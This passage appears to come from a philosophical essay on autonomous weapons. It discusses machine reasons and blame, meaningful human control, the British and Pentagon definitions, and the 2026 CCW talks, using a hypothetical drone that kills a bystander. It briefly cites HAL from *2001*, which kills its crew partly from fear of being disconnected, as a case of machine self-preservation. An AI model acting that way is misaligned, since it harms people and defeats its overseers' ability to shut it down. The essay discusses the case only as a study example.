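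The claim about reasons is more unusual, since better software would not answer it. Purves and his co-authors imagine a racist who joins an army because he wants to kill members of some ethnic group, but who attacks only lawful targets in a just war. Something seems wrong with sending him, even though he does what a good soldier would do. They argue that a machine cannot act for good reasons either, because it cannot act for any moral reasons.

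One objection, close to Arkin's case for reliable machines, is that a villager would prefer whichever army was less likely to kill her, whatever its soldiers or machines were thinking. Purves and his co-authors can accept this, because they claim only that the machine's lack of good reasons counts against using it, and saving enough lives could outweigh that. Similarly, a patient may choose a skilful surgeon who despises her over a kind but clumsy one, and still have reason to complain about being despised.

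A racist soldier is objectionable largely because of his hatred, but a drone has no motives, good or bad. A closer comparison would be a soldier who feels nothing about the people he kills and follows the rules because he finds it convenient. Many people would be uneasy about him too, though perhaps because they expect him to behave badly once the rules become inconvenient, in which case their worry is about reliability rather than motives.

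The objection also assumes that the machine makes the decision. Nobody objects that a bullet acts for no reason, because the shooter's reasons are the ones that matter. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard objects to treating a machine as making genuine decisions for which it is not responsible. If the commander decided to stop ammunition trucks to protect a town, then someone acted for the right reason when the drone fired.

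Sparrow's later paper, *Robots and respect*, faces the same difficulty. It examines the argument that killing people with autonomous weapons fails to respect their humanity, and concludes that the strongest version requires the robot itself to do the killing. If the robot is only a tool its users kill with, the argument depends on conventions about what respect requires, much as customs determine what counts as respect for a dead body. Sparrow thinks conventions are enough to justify demanding a ban. But they could change, and if most people came to regard drones as they now regard artillery, the argument would lose much of its force.

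### Could we blame the machine?

Dennett thinks that a machine can have intentions of its own. In his 1997 essay "When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?", he considered whether one could also be guilty. HAL is the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of a spaceship's crew. Dennett argues that moral responsibility requires the ability to have beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov that year, showed little sign of this ability, but HAL seems to have it. HAL might therefore be to blame, although it might also have excuses, such as conflicting orders or fear of being disconnected.

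By this standard, the road drone is clearly not morally responsible. It has a state that works like wanting to stop a truck, but it cannot consider whether it ought to want that. A language-model planner is a harder case because it can write at length about its own goals. Experiments that test its stated reasons could show whether this text describes anything that guides its actions.

Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it. We could lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but he thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move us to pity. If we punished it for a bombing and later found that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. Such a machine would be a moral person, and its death would matter no less than the death of the soldier it replaced.

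The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. One reply is that punishment can prevent future crimes, and that engineers can change a drone's behaviour by retraining it. But they would retrain every copy of the software, including thousands that had harmed no one, and nobody would think this unjust to those copies. Retraining is a repair, so it does not show that the drone deserved punishment.

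Sparrow may be wrong to tie blame so closely to punishment, since we can blame a war criminal who has died. Blame seems to need someone who could have understood the criticism. Nyholm reserves "responsible agency" for those who can follow criticism of their actions and either defend their actions or change their ways. The drone cannot do this. Software that printed an apology whenever it hit the wrong truck would not be doing it either, because it would print the same apology whether or not the criticism was fair.

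### Meaningful human control

If the machine cannot answer for its actions, it matters whether the people around it can. Hepworth and colleagues rejected meaningful human control as a standard because they took it to require someone who can step in. But in 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of it with two conditions, neither of which requires that anyone be able to step in.

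The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and its possible effects, and who accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

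Whether the drone met the tracking condition depends on what would have changed its behaviour. The commander had reason to stop ammunition and reason not to kill passers-by. The drone responded to the first reason imperfectly, by recognising the shape of a truck. If its software had no category for people, it did not respond to the second at all and would still have fired at a truck surrounded by children. It would also have fired if the gun crews who needed the ammunition had surrendered that morning. It therefore failed the condition even before it mistook the water truck for something else.

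The mistake alone would be harder to judge, because human gunners misidentify trucks too, and an occasional error does not prove that a weapon is out of control. But the condition does not specify how often a system must respond correctly, which Simpson and Müller's tolerance level was meant to settle.

Tracing responsibility to a person depends on what each person knew. Suppose the developers knew that the software often confused tankers with ammunition trucks but did not know where the army would use it. The commander knew that villagers fetched water along this road but had never seen the test results. Together they knew enough to expect the strike, but neither the developers nor the commander expected it. Each is at fault if they should have asked, but no one had the understanding that the condition requires. The army could have fixed this before launch by showing the commander the test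 results and letting her sign for the mission only if she understood them.

A working radio link would not necessarily have helped. On this account, an operator who sees only "following vehicle, will fire at the bend" and presses a button has less control than a commander who understands a simple weapon well and launches it without a link at an isolated target. Staff who approve a name on a list after a 20-second glance also lack the understanding that control requires on this account.

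An army could easily satisfy the tracing condition on paper. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns against confusing traceability with accountability, and more generally against reducing ethical conduct to technical compliance. A log could show that the commander gave the order at 14:02 without showing that she understood what she was ordering or that anyone asked her to justify it.

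Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, takes this criticism further. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), she argued that ethics had "taken a leave of absence" from warfare at machine speed. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in *Ethics & International Affairs* in September 2026, she argues that a decade of writing on the responsibility gap has not closed it in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. Most of the effort has gone into making systems comply with the law, or into "responsible AI" that engineers can build and officials can certify. Schwarz replies that what is lawful is not always ethical, and that responsibility in war "remains a human affair".

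She traces the word "responsibility" to Latin roots meaning to pledge something in return. On this view, being responsible means answering to other people, which requires regarding the people a weapon is used against as human beings and not as data points. The history of a word cannot prove a moral claim, but she identifies a requirement that a tolerance level leaves out. An army could meet every published standard for its drones without anyone who sent them having to think about the woman on the road.

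Her proposal is less useful for deciding who should answer for that woman's death. She wants us to ask whether what we are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. That is a good question for the officials who decide whether to buy ten thousand more drones, but the family would still need to know whether to question the commander, who chose the road, or the developers, who knew about the tankers.

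## Does it matter which words armed forces and treaties use?

When a strike kills a bystander, the way officials describe it can affect whether the family learns whom to question. A report that "the drone decided to fire" does not name anyone they could ask. Official wording also matters before any strike, because a government's definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons its rules on such weapons cover.

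### The British definition

In 2018 the British government defined autonomous weapons systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A weapon that found and attacked targets by itself did not qualify unless it also understood what its commander was trying to achieve. There is no agreed test for that kind of understanding, and if Searle's argument is sound, there cannot be one.

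The road drone would not count as an autonomous weapon under this definition. It selected a truck and killed a woman while nobody was watching, but nothing in its software recorded why ammunition mattered. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 would probably not count either, since its software apparently only searched for a propane tank. A government using this definition could field both weapons and truthfully tell its parliament that it had no autonomous weapons.

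A House of Lords committee on AI criticised the definition that year. *Lords AI committee*, a commentary by Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons, reports that the committee called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries and wanted the government to change it within eight months. The committee thought the definition kept Britain from taking a useful part in international talks, where most governments were discussing much simpler machines. It also feared "an ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry". Article 36 explains that this drift could happen if the armed forces adopted weapons that selected and attacked targets without acceptable human control but did not count as autonomous under the definition.

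The definition had some merit. People do use "autonomous" for thermostats, as Elkus complained, and many philosophers would agree that a machine that governs itself needs some grasp of what it is doing. But the committee was worried about the weapons, not about how to use the word. A ministry could reserve "autonomous" for machines that understand and still write rules for machines that don't, provided it gave the latter another name.

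### The American definition

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, describes a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. This definition mentions no mental states, and a tester can check whether a weapon meets it by switching the weapon on near some targets and leaving it alone. The road drone would meet it, and so would the Zaporizhzhia drone if the Ukrainian account is right.

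The word "can" is still open to argument. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons are able to run fully autonomously but are fielded by the Pentagon as semi-autonomous only because of policy. If the road drone normally needed an operator's approval for each strike but attacked without it whenever its link failed, an official could classify the drone as either semi-autonomous or fully autonomous.

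On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, within 90 days according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted the judgement of commanders and operators. A new directive could make all of these changes without changing the definition.

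The 90 days ended in early September. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on a Washington Post story, says the government had published no new version by late that month. The published policy was therefore still the directive's 2023 edition. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official Pentagon article, explains that the 2023 edition kept the duty of "appropriate care" on the commanders and operators who authorise or use these weapons.

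### Two principles from Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles. One says that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another says that states should not anthropomorphise the technology when "crafting potential policy measures".

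Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) describes the accountability principle as useful. People should arguably take it for granted, but they often don't. Some campaigners against autonomous weapons argue that the weapons "will not be able to apply the rules on proportionality", which assigns a commander's duty to the machine, because those rules bind people. Talk of machines "struggling to comply with the law" does the same. Article 36 thinks people do this by accident, and calls the principle against anthropomorphism "probably a useful reminder".

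Supporters of the weapons also misuse words. Another of the eleven principles asks states to consider using the technology "in upholding compliance" with the law of war. Article 36 objects that people can always comply by calling off an attack or not launching it. By this reasoning, Arkin's machine can't be called lawful, because only the people who use a machine can obey or break the law.

Article 36 is right about who has the duty, but the sentence "The drone cannot judge proportionality", though poorly worded, often contains a true claim. If the drone has no way to estimate what a load of ammunition is worth to the enemy, the commander has to make that estimate herself before launch, for two hours of traffic that she has not seen. If a diplomat deleted the sentence without replacing it, the text would no longer mention this limitation.

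Article 36 also identifies a problem that neither principle solves, which is that accountability could disappear without moving to a machine. A military might authorise a weapon to act so freely that its commander is formally accountable but not reasonably responsible for the results. Over time, accountability and responsibility might spread through the organisation until "neither really fall anywhere at all".

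### What the draft text asked of people

From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on a shared draft, which the group's chair called the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", which is close to the American wording. The draft adds that a weapon still belongs to the category if a person set the parameters of the target, so the road drone qualifies even though the commander set it to look for ammunition trucks.

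The draft uses words related to understanding, but applies them to people. States should use testing and training to make sure that those in charge understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, and should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". According to the draft, the law of war "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". The draft also repeats the 2019 principle on accountability and calls for states to have procedures for investigating incidents.

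The draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to provide it. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. They should make sure someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself.

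The road drone could meet most of these requirements. It was limited to two hours and one stretch of road, and a timer that disarmed its missile would count as self-deactivation even with the link down. A separate rule, which is harder to satisfy, prohibits using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. If the drone had no category for bystanders, the commander would have had to limit the harm to them another way, such as by choosing a road that nobody walked along.

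The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after late changes. Three days earlier, Human Rights Watch had urged states in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The final text seems to attach it only to "judgment". The chair used the phrase "control and human judgment" when he presented the report the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey's delegate used the same phrase in another United Nations transcript. Read literally, the phrase doesn't specify whether a person or a program has control.

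On the last day of the talks, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted from the text, 谭 reports, citing the Washington Post. The deleted passages required systems to work predictably and reliably, and called for users to consider ethics and for a person to review AI-identified targets before a strike. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The Pentagon's own 2023 directive contained several similar provisions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the final text a good enough basis for treaty negotiations.

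The consensus was partly just about wording. Turkey stated for the record that "control" and "human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia said that each state should decide what form control takes. So the experts avoided the vagueness of a machine's "understanding" but accepted some vagueness about a person's "judgment". That is still an improvement, because investigators can ask an officer what she considered before she launched the drone.

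Britain "warmly" welcomed the report, which the chair said still characterised the weapons. If the report kept the December approach, Britain has accepted, at least for these talks, a description of the weapons that does not depend on whether a machine understands anything.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In November 2026 the parties to the CCW met for five days to decide what to do with the experts' work. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account of the conference, records how the proposed mandate shrank.

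| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
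| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia had said in September that existing law applied in full, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with the law. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept, and Britain wanted one that would "command broad support" and preserve the September consensus. Turkey did not want the experts' work to lead to a binding treaty.

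According to Anews, the result gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the way to a binding treaty was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee had backed a call for negotiations a month earlier.

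The loss of "negotiate" may have little practical effect, though campaigners treated it as a defeat and it shows how little Russia was willing to promise. The CCW works by consensus, so Russia could also have blocked a treaty at the end of a process called negotiation. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" seems worse, because those words would have committed states to an instrument that forbade or limited something. The mandate does not oblige states to prohibit any weapons, although the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the talks would clarify which ones they can prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

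### How a phrase can move blame

Annett and Giordano's phrase "insubordination by algorithm" can influence an investigation even if nobody takes it literally. When a soldier disobeys a clear order, we mostly blame the soldier and sympathise with the officer. Calling a drone "insubordinate" suggests that its order was clear too, so investigators will look for a fault inside the drone. They may never ask who wrote an order that software could carry out in a way nobody wanted, or who gave the software permission to act on it.

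The sentence "The software took an action that its order allowed and its testers had not anticipated" describes the same event and raises both questions. The 2012 Pentagon directive uses similar language. It lists human error, coding errors, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, and an investigator can look for evidence of each.

The campaigners' term "killer robots" has a similar problem, because it describes the machine as the killer. Even Article 36 has used it in the title of a statement. The term attracts attention, and the campaigners who use it plainly hold governments responsible. It is less clear how a jury would hear it, since some jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment assigned fault to an AI system without being prompted by such a phrase.

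Language without mental terms can hide just as much. Both the Pentagon's directive and the rolling text use the phrase "unintended engagements", which attributes no thoughts to the machine but also leaves out who launched the weapon, what it hit and whether anyone died.

### Four sentences rewritten

A functional rewrite replaces a claim about the drone's mind with a claim about what one of its parts did. Each version below leaves something out.

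| Common sentence | What it reveals and hides | Functional version | What that reveals and hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The drone wanted the truck." | Reveals that it would have kept after the truck. Hides who set the goal | "The software ranked the truck above everything else in view and changed its route to reach it." | Reveals behaviour that a tester can check. Still hides who set the ranking |
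| "The drone thought the truck carried ammunition." | Reveals that it acted on a false label. Hides how often this happens | "The classifier mislabels one water truck in ten, and it mislabelled this one." | Reveals an error rate that people could have known before launch. Hides that the whole attack followed from the label |
| "The drone decided to fire." | Reveals that no person approved this strike. Hides the decision to launch | "The drone fired when the label and its position met the conditions in a plan that its developers wrote." | Reveals the conditions and their authors. Hides whether the drone compared firing with taking another look |
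| "The drone understood the commander's intent." | Reveals that it did something sensible that the order had not spelled out. Hides how much of the purpose it had no record of | "When the first truck turned off, the drone searched for another." | Reveals what it did. Hides whether it would have stopped if the gun crews had surrendered |

The functional versions are easier to check, but only one of them mentions a person. An inquiry would also have to say what people did, as in "The commander sent the drone out for two hours without asking for its test results." That information matters more to the family than whether the inquiry writes "wanted" or "ranked".

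### Would it be safer to ban "wants" and "intends"?

An army could go further and remove words like these from its manuals. The argument against doing so is that they convey useful predictions briefly. A soldier who hears that the drone "wants the truck" can expect it to look for another route if the road is blocked, but hearing that "the classifier's output exceeded its threshold" tells her nothing about where the drone will go next. Soldiers taught to think of the drone only as a set of components might expect it to behave like a landmine and wait for something to come to it.

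This is a good objection to engineering jargon, but functional language can describe goals too. "Until four o'clock it will look for trucks on this road, and it will fly up to two miles to find another way round" gives the soldier more information than "it wants the truck", because it includes the limits. Testers can also check whether the prediction is right, and it doesn't suggest that the drone cares about anything or would feel bad about hitting the wrong vehicle.

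The functional sentence is much longer, so a sergeant under fire will say "it's going for the bridge". The 2019 principle covers only policymaking, so it is no reason to correct her. She could hear the longer version in a briefing before the mission, then use the short one knowing what it stands for. A test report or an inquiry needs the longer version because its readers may have to decide whether to field the drone again.

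Sometimes nobody will know enough to write the longer description of a system's behaviour. If a drone has been trained only on northbound ammunition trucks, testers should report that nobody has tried it on southbound ones. Writing "It wants ammunition trucks" would hide that gap from the commander.
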